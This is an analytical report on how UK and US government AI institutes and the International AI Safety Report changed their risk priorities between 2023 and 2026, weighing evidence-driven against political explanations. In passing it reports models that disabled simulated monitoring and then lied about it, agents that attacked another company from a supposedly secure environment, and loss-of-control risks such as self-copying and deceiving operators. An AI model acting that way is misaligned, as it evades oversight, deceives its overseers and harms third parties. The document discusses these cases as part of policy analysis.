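# How government AI institutes and the International AI Safety Report changed their account of AI risk, 2023 to 2026

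## The institutes, the reports and their original remits

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) are government bodies that test advanced AI systems and advise officials about the dangers they find. Both date from the same week in November 2023 as the International AI Safety Report, a survey of research on AI risk chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Over the next three years, both institutes dropped "safety" from their names and concentrated on national security, while the report narrowed the range of risks it covers. Some people think governments were responding to evidence as AI systems grew more capable, and others think the reasons were political. Critics also object that these changes drew attention away from harms people already suffer, such as discrimination by automated systems.

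The dispute is over risk framing, meaning which harms from AI count as priorities, how to group them, and how likely or severe to call them. Judging whether the framing changed requires knowing the original framing.

### The Bletchley Park summit

The British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, took part, along with the European Union. They agreed a joint statement, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The declaration contains two rather different lists of concerns.

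The Bletchley Declaration first describes significant risks from AI already used in housing, employment, education, health and justice. It lists human rights, fairness, accountability, transparency, bias and privacy among the issues that need attention, and calls them all "critically important". It then discusses the "frontier", meaning the most capable general-purpose AI, which can perform a wide variety of tasks, and any narrower system with comparably dangerous abilities. The risks it identifies there are deliberate misuse and "unintended issues of control", where a system does something other than what people intended. The signatories were most concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

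The signatories treated the two lists differently, though they did not rank one above the other. They set a detailed agenda for working together on frontier AI, which included a shared scientific understanding and national policies based on risk. For the broad list, they welcomed work already under way in international forums and promised to cooperate there.

British officials planned the summit around two kinds of risk. The UK government's introductory paper, *AI Safety Summit*, names them as misuse and loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. For other harms, officials pointed to work at the OECD, the Council of Europe and elsewhere, and added that their choice was "not to minimise the wider societal risks". The UK government therefore had the idea of giving frontier risks their own forum, and leaving much of the rest to others,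 before any of the institutes were renamed. It is less clear that governments wanted to limit the new institutes to frontier risks too. The British institute's founding paper, published on the second day of the summit, suggests a wider remit.

### The UK institute

The UK institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a research team that ministers announced in April 2023 and backed with an initial £100 million. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the taskforce's permanent successor on 26 October, according to *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, a letter from the technology secretary to a House of Lords committee (Donelan, 2023). Her department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), set out the institute's remit a week later.

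According to DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI". This is an odd mission for a public body, since there is no particular harm in it to prevent, only ignorance. The institute would pursue it by evaluating advanced systems, doing basic research on AI safety, and passing information between governments, companies, academics and the public. For the evaluations DSIT gave four areas of interest:

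- Dual-use capabilities, or how far a model could help someone commit cybercrime, do dangerous biology or chemistry, acquire weapons or run a disinformation campaign.
- Societal impacts, including psychological effects, privacy harms, manipulation, biased outputs, damage to democracy and systemic discrimination.
- System safety and security, which covers how well a model's safeguards stand up to a determined attacker.
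- Loss of control, tested through abilities such as deceiving human operators, copying itself, or adapting when people try to intervene.

Bias and discrimination were therefore part of the institute's original remit. DSIT expected to do part of the work on societal impacts after a model's release, using usage data and incident reports, and it suggested research into techniques for finding bias in training data. *UK launches AI Safety Institute*, a trade-press notice in Government Business, likewise said the institute would explore everything "from social harms like bias and misinformation, to the most unlikely but extreme risk".

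DSIT also left itself room to change the institute's priorities. It wrote in the founding paper that early evaluations would "likely" cover the four areas, that the list would probably grow, and that the institute would adjust its activities within its headline mission. This makes the paper hard to use as a standard for judging later changes. If the institute later did less work on discrimination and more on cyberattacks, it would be departing from the 2023 balance, but it could fairly claim that the founding paper had always allowed this.

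DSIT wrote that the institute "is not a regulator" and would neither certify any system as "safe" nor take responsibility for a company's decision to release one. Its access to unreleased models depended on companies' goodwill. The leading companies had pledged priority access to the Taskforce, and ministers said they would seek the same for the institute, its successor. In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether the government planned to add binding regulatory functions. Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) records the minister's reply that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use. A year later, in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), dated 30 November, Andy Burnham still "asked", rather than required, AI companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent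 evaluation.

The AI Security Institute says its work includes testing leading systems before their public release, working with companies to make them safer, informing policymakers in Britain and allied governments, and funding outside research with more than £15 million in grants. It employs over a hundred technical experts, according to the AI minister, Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*. Its directors also sent Prime Minister Burnham a briefing on growing risks, which he asked the institute to publish. The briefing appeared the same day as de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

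In 2023 DSIT promised to fund the institute at the Taskforce's 2024–25 level every year until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show that it still needed the money. On 22 July 2026 the government broke up DSIT and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, as the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) explains. The mission statement now on the AI Security Institute's government page no longer mentions surprise and is to "equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI".

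### The US centre

The American institute's founding document is less detailed. It is a press release, *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023), which the U.S. Department of Commerce published while Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was in Britain for the summit. Biden signed an executive order on AI the same week. The press release announced a US AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. The institute's job was "to lead the U.S. government's efforts on AI safety and trust", above all by evaluating the most advanced models.

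The institute's tasks were typical of a standards agency. It would support work on standards for testing AI models and for making them safe and secure, set further standards for checking whether AI had generated a piece of content, and give researchers facilities in which to "evaluate emerging AI risks and address known impacts". The release has no counterpart to the British list of four areas. It doesn't mention bias, biological weapons or loss of control, and "known impacts" could cover almost any harm that AI was already doing. There is therefore less evidence for a claim that the US centre later abandoned a founding commitment than for the same claim about the UK institute. However, "security" does appear in the first description of the US institute's work.

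Raimondo announced a strategy for the institute in May 2024, at the opening of the second summit, in Seoul. NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* also describes her plans for a global network of similar bodies, which would meet in the San Francisco area, where the institute had recently opened an office.

Like its British counterpart, the US centre cannot compel companies to do anything. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, compares it with the federal road safety agency, which crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets national standards. AI companies, by contrast, agreed voluntarily under Biden to share details of their models and follow the government's testing guidelines. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's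 budget. In November 2026 it had no permanent leader, and the head of NIST was also its acting director.

### The international report

The third body of work, the International AI Safety Report, involves no testing. The countries at Bletchley agreed to a "State of the Science" report on advanced AI, and the British government commissioned Bengio, a Turing Award winner at the Université de Montréal, to chair it. DSIT said the report would summarise the best existing research and make no policy recommendations. An interim version followed in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025.

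Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) kept to those terms in the second full edition. A team of more than 30 writers drafts the text. Outside specialists, industry and civil society groups comment on it, as does an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The panel gives only technical feedback, and the writers have full discretion over the content. The published list of nominating countries includes China but not the United States.

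The International AI Safety Report describes its purpose as helping policymakers deal with an "evidence dilemma". AI abilities grow faster than evidence about their dangers, so governments may commit to measures that do not work if they act early, or leave the public unprotected if they wait for proof.

The report is closely tied to the UK institute. Nine of the 14 people in the 2026 secretariat worked there, and the other five worked at Mila, the Quebec research institute to which Bengio belongs. British public money therefore pays for at least part of the organising, and the Crown owns the copyright. These ties do not show that the institute steers the report's conclusions, but they do mean that when both shift in the same direction, the two shifts may not be independent evidence.

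Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into three categories:

- Malicious use is harm by people who deliberately use AI to cause it. A fraudster who has a model write scam messages is an example.
- Malfunctions are harms that nobody intended. A chatbot that gives a patient false medical advice has malfunctioned, and so, on a far larger scale, would a system that escaped human control.
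- Systemic risks come from the widespread deployment of AI across society and the economy, even where each system works as designed. The effect on jobs is the plainest case. (The EU's AI Act uses the same phrase for something else, namely large-scale dangers from the most capable models.)

The International AI Safety Report sorts risks by cause, not by severity. A break-in at a hospital's computer network counts as malicious use if a criminal directed the AI, and as a malfunction if an AI agent did it unasked while carrying out a harmless task, even if the damage is identical. The report can also add or drop topics under any heading without changing the categories, and the 2026 edition covered only "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities.

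### Name, remit, work and judgement

Much of the argument about these bodies conflates four things that can change separately: a body's name, the official remit its government has given it, its daily work, and its staff's judgement of how likely or severe each risk is. The daily work depends on whom the body hires, what it spends and which models it can access. A minister can change a name in one speech, but redirecting the daily work of a hundred specialists usually takes longer.

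On 14 February 2025, at the Munich Security Conference, the new technology secretary announced that Britain's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to a parliamentary committee chair ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications". Security was already in the institute's remit, since the 2023 paper contains the sentence "Both AI safety and security are in scope." The change of name doesn't show whether the institute's work changed, because researchers could have continued the same tests afterwards, or managers could have cancelled them months before. Nor does it show whether judgements about risk changed. In 2023 the government put loss of control within the remit while publicly describing the most extreme risk as the most unlikely, and its experts could later come to think that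 risk more likely without any change to the name or the remit.

The meaning of "security" also changed. In 2023 DSIT defined "AI security" as protecting AI systems from attackers, and "AI safety" as preventing any harm from AI, deliberate or accidental. Kyle's examples of security risks were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. All of these involve people using AI to harm others, so they count as safety risks under the 2023 definitions.

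The international report has kept the same name in every edition since January 2025, although its scope has changed. The US centre has had three names. The latest was in use by 12 October 2026, when Reuters published *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the order replacing the term "artificial intelligence", which President Trump had signed two weeks earlier.

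The main dates between November 2023 and December 2026 are these:

| Date | Body | Event |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | UK institute | Founded as the AI Safety Institute |
| November 2023 | US centre | Announced as the US AI Safety Institute |
| May 2024 | International report | Interim report |
| January 2025 | International report | First full edition |
| 14 February 2025 | UK institute | Renaming as the AI Security Institute |
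| June 2025 | US centre | Renaming as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
| Late 2025 | International report | Two Key Updates, shorter papers between editions |
| February 2026 | International report | Second full edition |
| Autumn 2026 | US centre | Renaming as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) |

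## The case that priorities followed the evidence

The people who announced these changes gave reasons for them. Kyle, the British technology secretary, defended the UK institute's new name and focus in February 2025. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, did the same for the US centre that June, and Bengio explained the international report's narrower scope in February 2026. None of them set out a complete argument, and Kyle partly denied that there was any change to defend. But their texts overlap enough to yield a fairly strong case:

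1. The most capable AI systems are getting better at things that could do severe harm.
2. Governments have classified knowledge, and access to AI models, that outsiders lack.
3. Small bodies cannot study everything, so they have to choose.
4. Other institutions can deal with the broader harms.

If all four premises hold, the institutes and the report should concentrate on a few severe risks from the most capable systems. Neither minister stated the third premise outright, and Lutnick did not offer the fourth.

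### Rising capabilities

*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* described a "clear upward trend" over the previous 18 months in the AI capabilities most relevant to national security. In 2024, for the first time, models had answered sets of chemistry and biology questions at the level of someone with a PhD. Kyle thought it almost certain that these capabilities would keep improving. All the models the institute tested were vulnerable to attacks that get round their safeguards.

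This premise has become easier to defend since then. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, reports that the US government asked the AI company Anthropic to restrict access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of what they could do in cyberattacks.

A good exam score does not show that a model would enable someone to build a weapon. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), published a month before Kyle's speech, noted that anyone trying to build a biological or chemical weapon would still need substantial resources and expertise. A more basic problem is that general-purpose models tend to improve at many things at once, so a rise in capability is not by itself a reason to prioritise weapons and hacking. The report listed scams, sexual abuse imagery, biased outputs and privacy violations as well-established harms,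 while evidence on AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control was only "gradually emerging". It also found that evidence of bias had grown. If priorities had simply followed the evidence of harm, they might well have shifted toward the established harms instead. The argument that priorities followed the evidence works only if it is restricted to severe harms, and severity is a judgement about what could happen as much as a finding about what has happened.

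Evidence also accumulates faster on risks that are easy to study. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that policymakers who rely on existing evidence will neglect problems that are hard to study, and that most of AI's effects on society are hard to predict in a laboratory. A government team can test a model on a set of chemistry questions in an afternoon. Finding out whether a model subtly disadvantages some job applicants takes much longer, and the result depends on how employers use the model.

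Kyle also said that little had changed, which is a further difficulty for his account. In a written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, he described the new name as a better reflection of priorities the team had "always focussed on". In *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the UK government's press release on the day of the speech, he promised that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. Brooksl reports that Kyle told an interviewer he wanted to "be honest with the public about the work we're actually doing".

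If that is right, the 18-month trend cannot have caused the institute's focus on security, because the focus came before most of the trend. The claim that priorities followed the evidence would then have to be replaced by a weaker one, that officials made an early bet on which risks would matter and later tests seemed to support it. That is a respectable defence of the priorities, but it implies that the new name openly acknowledged a focus the institute already had, and that the evidence mattered less than the Munich speech suggested.

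### What only governments can see

Governments can check a model's answers against classified knowledge of weapons that most academics cannot see. Bengio acknowledged in the 2025 edition that a comprehensive assessment of biological and chemical risk was difficult because much of the relevant research is classified. In his letter to the Commons committee, Kyle named the partners who could help the UK institute make such assessments, including the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (the defence ministry's research arm) and the National Cyber Security Centre.

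In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick told the US centre to coordinate with a similar set of partners: the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies. But he put it in charge only of "unclassified evaluations", so the classified knowledge mostly stays elsewhere.

The evidence is good for the other half of the premise, access to unreleased models. According to Hiscott and colleagues, OpenAI at first offered GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" in the summer of 2026 because the US government wanted time to assess what the model could do. OpenAI released it publicly on 9 July.

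Outsiders cannot check secret evidence, so the public has to take part of the case on trust. Kyle said in Munich that the institute would test models from any country and share the results with allies, but could not discuss those results publicly. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a more recent case, in which the White House announced a framework for evaluating the most capable models but chose not to publish it. There may be excellent reasons for this secrecy, since a detailed account of how a model helps someone make a nerve agent would help others trying to make one.

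The premise also can't justify the international report's focus on frontier AI, so Bengio needs a different reason for it. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, pointed out that the report's first version relied entirely on published sources and had no way to include classified or proprietary data.

### Choosing, and leaving the rest to others

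The two institutes are too small to study every risk, and a report cannot cover them all. Drawing on an expert workshop in July 2024, Pouget and colleagues warned that a wider assessment would take longer to write and give governments more to disagree about.

However, a shortage of capacity can explain why the institutes had to drop some work, but not which work they dropped. Kyle and Lutnick also added work while narrowing the focus. Kyle created a criminal misuse team to study crime with the Home Office, including the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. Lutnick asked the small US centre to compare American systems with those of adversaries, track the adoption of foreign AI, look for hidden backdoors, and resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad.

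In August 2024, before either institute changed its name, Pouget and colleagues proposed dividing the work of assessing AI between the United Nations and independent scientists. The UN would run a broad assessment with deep involvement from its member states, while the scientists would produce a narrower annual report on the risks of advanced AI. Bengio and colleagues adopted much the same division in the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report. In his foreword, Bengio wrote that he and his team had narrowed the scope after "extensive consultation", partly to complement the UN's new scientific panel on AI.

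The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI did then cover the broader topics. Its *Preliminary Report*, published on 1 July 2026, deals with human rights, democracy, the economy, the environment and child safety, among many other subjects. It came five months after the narrower international report, so Bengio's team gave up topics before anyone could see how well the panel would handle them. The panel also covers security, so the two reports overlap and are less clearly divided than Pouget and colleagues had intended. They also saw a drawback in their own proposal, because a narrow report could look like an official ranking with advanced AI risks at the top and frustrate countries that worry more about missing out on the technology.

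The fourth premise is harder to sustain for the UK institute. Kyle told the committee that his department was addressing bias through its Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports remedies for discrimination, and through work on AI assurance, which checks that organisations adopt AI responsibly. He did not say that either would test the most capable models before release. If the institute has access that nobody else has, as the second premise holds, then nobody else can examine an unreleased model for the harms the institute leaves out. That undermines the fourth premise, at least for harms that testers could catch before release.

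### Three tests for choosing a risk

Even someone who accepts all four premises still needs a way to pick the risks. Lutnick, Bengio and Kyle each used a different one.

Lutnick told the US centre to look at capabilities that may threaten national security, and within those to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Bengio and colleagues chose "emerging risks", those at the frontier, because scientists understand these least. Kyle chose serious risks "with security implications". Lutnick therefore selected risks by whether they can be demonstrated, Bengio and colleagues by how poorly they are understood, and Kyle by the kind of damage they would cause.

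Lutnick did not mention loss of control, and whether it meets his test depends on what "demonstrable" means. If it means that the harm has already happened, loss of control does not qualify, but AI-enabled biological attacks might not have qualified either, since Bengio's 2025 edition did not count them among the established harms. Lutnick more likely meant that testers can show the dangerous ability in an experiment, in which case parts of the risk qualify. Bengio and colleagues cite laboratory tests in which models disabled simulated monitoring and then made false statements about what they had done. Hiscott and colleagues report that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents went further and attacked the AI company Hugging Face from a supposedly secure internal environment.

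Nobody has demonstrated the full loss-of-control scenario, and a demonstration would come too late to be useful. By Lutnick's test, loss of control therefore ranked low in June 2025 and ranks somewhat higher now, largely because something went wrong in between. Casper and colleagues illustrate the general point with the space shuttle Challenger, which had flown successfully nine times before the launch that destroyed it. That record helped persuade engineers to neglect the warnings.

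Loss of control comes near the top on Bengio's test. Some experts consider outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible, while others think AI systems will never have the necessary abilities. Few risks, if any, divide informed people more. But the test only selects topics. Bengio and colleagues caution that including a risk does not necessarily mean it is likely or severe, so the contents page is not a ranking.

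Kyle also ranked loss of control highly, but because of its potential consequences. He said in Munich that losing oversight of advanced AI "would be catastrophic", while admitting that the full extent of the risk was unknown. In the letter to the committee he was less emphatic, raising the danger from "the models themselves" only near the end, as a future risk.

AI-enabled fraud gives almost the reverse order. It is among the easiest risks to demonstrate. Kyle described criminals who impersonated bank officials on a live video call and stole $25 million. Lutnick nevertheless left fraud out, presumably because ordinary fraud does not threaten national security, while Kyle included it because he counted crime as a security matter. Bengio and colleagues also kept it, but they seem to have applied their test rather loosely. By their own account, many of the tools are free or cheap and need no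 technical skill, so they are hardly at the frontier, and researchers lack good data on how common the crime is.

Cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons pass all three tests, which is probably the strongest support for the official case. People who disagreed about how to choose priorities still chose the same core risks. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it might be, however, because the governments at Bletchley had already singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology in 2023, so people may have started from a shared list and found different reasons for it.

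### The evidence dilemma

Bengio's test is the only one of the three with a worked-out argument. It comes from the evidence dilemma, in which policymakers risk either acting too early or waiting too long. Waiting too long is worse if AI capabilities jump suddenly, because the harm may then be impossible to prevent.

One such jump came after the 2025 edition was finished on 5 December 2024 and before it was published in January. OpenAI announced results for a new model, o3, including a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that Bengio had thought out of reach until recently. He had to add a note at the front warning that AI had gained capabilities since his team wrote its risk assessments.

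Bengio mentioned two partial ways out of the dilemma: commitments that trigger specific safeguards when new evidence of a risk appears, and rules that make developers provide evidence of safety before they release a model. Both depend on somebody looking for the evidence in advance, so the dilemma is a reason to study uncertain risks. Research is most valuable when its result could change a decision. Another study confirming that scammers clone voices would probably change very little, but a reliable test of whether a model can evade its monitors might change what a government allows companies to deploy.

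But many risks are uncertain, and the dilemma is not a reason to study some of them over others. AI's effects on jobs and democracy are uncertain, for example, as are its subtler biases. Bengio described the dilemma in 2025 in an edition that covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, and the UN panel described it in 2026 in a report that covers seven broad subjects. If the dilemma is as consistent with a wide scope as with a narrow one, it cannot have justified the narrowing.

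Choosing among risks requires some further principle. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind, proposes preparing early for severe harms that could arise from foreseeable capability improvements, and deferring risks that would require improvements not yet foreseeable. This principle is more definite than "the frontier", and it gives a reason to set some speculative dangers aside. The debate then shifts to which improvements are foreseeable, and experts disagree about this for loss of control in particular.

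Casper and colleagues would rather not set priorities so early. They see thin evidence as a reason to require companies to register their models, report serious incidents and submit to outside assessment, because such rules produce information about every kind of risk. They listed 15 such measures, the first being a government AI institute. By their count in February 2025, the month of Kyle's speech, the institute was the only one the UK had in place. One small team's choice of what to study therefore mattered much more than it would have if the UK had also adopted the other 14.

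## The case that politics set the priorities

The rival explanation is that new governments wanted different things from AI. Elections in 2024 replaced the governments that had founded the UK institute and the US centre. Their successors, Labour in Britain and Donald Trump's administration in the US, treated AI largely as a source of economic growth. Britain also had reasons to stay close to a White House that was impatient with talk of AI safety. On this account, new findings about risk had little influence on the governments' decisions, though they were useful for defending those decisions.

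Such a change would have been easy to make. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on weaknesses in AI governance, points out that the UK institute is based on a ministerial decision rather than legislation. A new minister could redirect it without asking Parliament to change the law.

### Who makes the argument

Paulo Carvão, a former IBM executive who is now a senior fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, makes the fullest version of the argument about the US in *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025). He and his co-authors describe two competing visions of AI governance. One emphasises long-term risks and public accountability. The other, which they call "accelerationism", puts innovation, speed and global competitiveness first. They think the US centre's new name marks a move towards accelerationism.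 They point to a proposal that OpenAI sent the White House in March 2025, three months before the renaming, to turn the institute into a single "front door" through which AI companies would deal with the federal government.

Carvão and his co-authors also analysed 10,068 public comments on the Trump administration's planned AI strategy. They classed 41% of the submissions from large technology companies as accelerationist, while close to 94% of civil society respondents focused on the public interest, responsible AI and safety. This is some evidence about whom the administration listened to, but most of the large companies' submissions weren't classed as accelerationist. The commenters also weren't a random sample of the public, and their comments were about the whole strategy, not the institute.

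Carvão was less worried in his first article than in his second, though his view of what had happened changed less than his level of worry. In the first, the day after the announcement, he called it possibly "a positive step" and noted that the centre would keep some of its original objectives. However, he already thought that the wider social side of AI safety was "out of fashion under the current administration".

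Journalists made a similar case about Britain within a day of the news. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, wrote that the new mission seemed to be part of a strategy of "falling into lockstep" with Trump's. The Stack's *UK.gov takes a sharp right on AI governance* also presented the renaming as bringing Britain closer to the American approach and to the AI company Anthropic.

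Supporters of the new American policy also credited politics with the changes. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* welcomed Vance's speech in Paris that February as a rejection of risk-averse, European-style regulation. Whether politics caused the changes is therefore partly a separate question from whether they were good.

### From the British election to the US renaming

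Labour won the British general election in July 2024. The new government then stepped away from calls to regulate AI, according to Coulter (2025) in *UK drops 'safety' in AI Security Institute rebrand*. The retreat seems to have been gradual. In November 2024 Kyle was still promising legislation within a year, according to Jackson (2025) in *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*. The bill would have required companies to keep their voluntary pledges to submit their most capable models for government testing. In January 2025 Keir Starmer, then prime minister, released the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which Jackson says focused on innovation and made little mention of safety.

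Trump took office on 20 January 2025 and repealed Biden's executive order on AI within hours, as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) notes. That order had required companies to share safety data on advanced systems with the federal government. The repeal did not abolish the US institute.

At this point Britain might still have taken a different approach from the US. On 7 February, Chatham House's *Trump, Stargate, DeepSeek* (2025) raised the possibility that the UK and the EU could lead on AI safety while the US took a "brakes-off" approach to regulation.

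The AI Action Summit opened in Paris three days later, without the US institute. On 11 February Vance (2025), in *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, told delegates he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and said that American AI must stay free of "ideological bias" and never become a tool for "authoritarian censorship". Hodges (2025), in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, quotes his caveat that safety concerns do not all "go out the window". Vance also accused authoritarian regimes of using stolen AI to strengthen their military intelligence, so national security was still an acceptable topic for this administration even when safety was not.

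Sixty countries, including France, China and India, signed the summit's declaration in favour of "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI, but Britain and the United States did not. A British spokesperson, quoted in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, said the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, told the BBC it was hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with.

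Two days later, on 13 February, Kyle and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025). It commits both sides to explore how AI could help people use public services. It also mentions scientific research, infrastructure, support for start-ups, and Anthropic's data on how people use its models across the economy. The agreement is voluntary, is not legally binding and does not affect later purchasing decisions. Kyle announced it on 14 February together with the institute's new name, and the UK government presented both as ways to "unleash" economic growth.

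The joint announcement is good evidence that ministers saw the institute as part of their economic strategy, but weaker evidence that Anthropic influenced the institute's priorities. Anthropic was already working with the institute, which had tested Claude models before release, and the memorandum says their research on capabilities and security risks will continue. The arrangement does mean that the government promotes Anthropic's products while the institute investigates their dangers, which is awkward for the institute because it depends on the company's goodwill for access.

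In the US, the institute's survival was in doubt. Fortune (2025) cited reports on 20 February that the administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees, and called the institute "effectively done for". The institute survived, and Lutnick announced its new name and purpose on 3 June.

### What the timing can show

The sequence of events suggests that politics influenced the priorities, particularly since Kyle spoke three days after Vance. But timing alone can't show which causes mattered, because at least three possible causes were already present in February 2025: Labour's growth strategy, Trump's return, and the 18 months of rising AI capabilities that Kyle cited.

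Vance's speech probably came too late to matter much. The memorandum with Anthropic, signed two days later, already uses the name AI Security Institute. Kyle's announcement also included a new team working with the Home Office and a partnership with defence scientists. Officials are unlikely to have arranged all this in two days. If American politics influenced the decision, the influence more likely began with Trump's election in November 2024, or with what British officials learned of the administration's plans before the summit.

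Labour had been in power for seven months when the institute got its new name, so the British election is not a good explanation by itself, although SC Media UK linked the name directly to the change of government. It is also not obvious why a centre-left party would want to drop bias from the institute's work, so the growth strategy and relations with Washington seem better explanations than party ideology.

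Security was also in the institute's remit from 2023, before either election, so neither Labour nor Trump can have introduced it as a priority. In February 2025 the UK government added an explicit exclusion, announcing that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Politics therefore better explains why ministers excluded those topics than why they kept security.

Some US politicians wanted a name without "safety" before Trump returned to office. Axios (2025) reports that a bipartisan bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, which passed committee in 2024, would have established a Center for AI Advancement and Reliability. The bill is evidence against Trump's victory being the sole cause of the name change, but it still points to a political cause.

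Comparing countries is more informative than comparing dates. Canada and Singapore, both American partners, still had institutes with "safety" in their names in mid-2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Both had seen much the same published evidence of rising capabilities as Britain, and both had to deal with Trump. So neither the evidence nor American pressure was enough to make a government drop "safety" from the name, and Britain's own choices must explain part of the difference. France's president used the Paris summit to defend regulation, yet the country's institute is called the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security, so a government can evidently prefer "security" without following Washington.

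The joint refusal in Paris is weaker evidence than it looks, for a similar reason. The Law Gazette observed that Britain and the US declined to sign "apparently for contrary reasons". Britain complained that the declaration had too little on governance and national security, while the Trump administration was hostile to international governance of AI in general. Britain also signed separate agreements at the summit on sustainability and cybersecurity. Downing Street denied any American influence, with a spokesman saying "This isn't about the US", as quoted in LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025).

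A denial like this is weak evidence on its own, because a government that had given way to an ally would say the same. Twycross (2025), a minister writing to a member of the House of Lords that July, repeated the official reasons almost word for word, which shows that the government had an agreed line but not that the line was true. However, the stated reason does fit what Kyle did three days later. If ministers had already decided to present AI risk as a matter of national security, that decision would explain both the refusal and the new name, so the two events would not count as separate signs of American influence.

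*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) takes an intermediate position, treating the renaming of the British and American institutes and the changing titles of the summits as moves in a common direction, each with "an independent cause". The paper does not identify those causes, but it is right that governments can move in the same direction without a shared plan.

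### Evidence of intent

Internal documents could reveal more than dates can about whether politics set the priorities. The most useful would be the advice officials gave Kyle about the name, including when they first proposed it and which alternatives he rejected. Records of conversations with American officials and AI companies before February 2025 would also help, as would testimony from the staff who drafted the new remit. The public evidence is more limited, and it is much better for the US than for Britain.

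Commerce Secretary Lutnick stated a political motive himself, so it does not have to be inferred from the timing. The U.S. Department of Commerce published his statement under a headline that called the new centre "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science", and in it he said he was acting under Trump's direction. He complained that "censorship and regulations" had long been imposed under the guise of national security, and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators.

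On 29 May, five days before the announcement, two sources told Axios that the administration planned to call the body the Center for AI Safety and Leadership. If the sources were right, someone removed "safety" from the name in the final days, and a scientific finding is unlikely to have prompted that. However, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) also reports that an early draft of the press release gave the body largely the same responsibilities as before, which is a reason not to read too much into the name.

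A later American case supports this argument more clearly. In 2026 NIST removed "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Consortium, a group of outside organisations that helps develop guidelines and standards. According to The National (2026), NIST said the change reflected new goals, including innovation and adoption, and would help it carry out Trump's AI action plan.

For Britain, the most revealing evidence is probably in Kyle's speech. He told his audience in Munich that the institute's scientists were "not looking into freedom of speech" and were "not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination". Here he was answering an accusation rather than reporting a finding about risk, and the accusation closely resembles the one Vance had made in Paris about ideological bias and censorship. Kyle also praised American companies for their lead in taking security seriously, and said that testing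 was no "barrier to market access". Free speech is debated in British politics too, so his remarks about it need not have been for Washington's benefit, but they are hard to explain as a response to chemistry and biology tests.

Kyle also justified the change in his letter to the Commons committee by saying that it brought the institute into line with "public expectations", which is a political reason in the ordinary democratic sense. He cited no polling. Say's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* reports that Birtwistle thought narrowing the institute's focus was out of step with what the public wanted.

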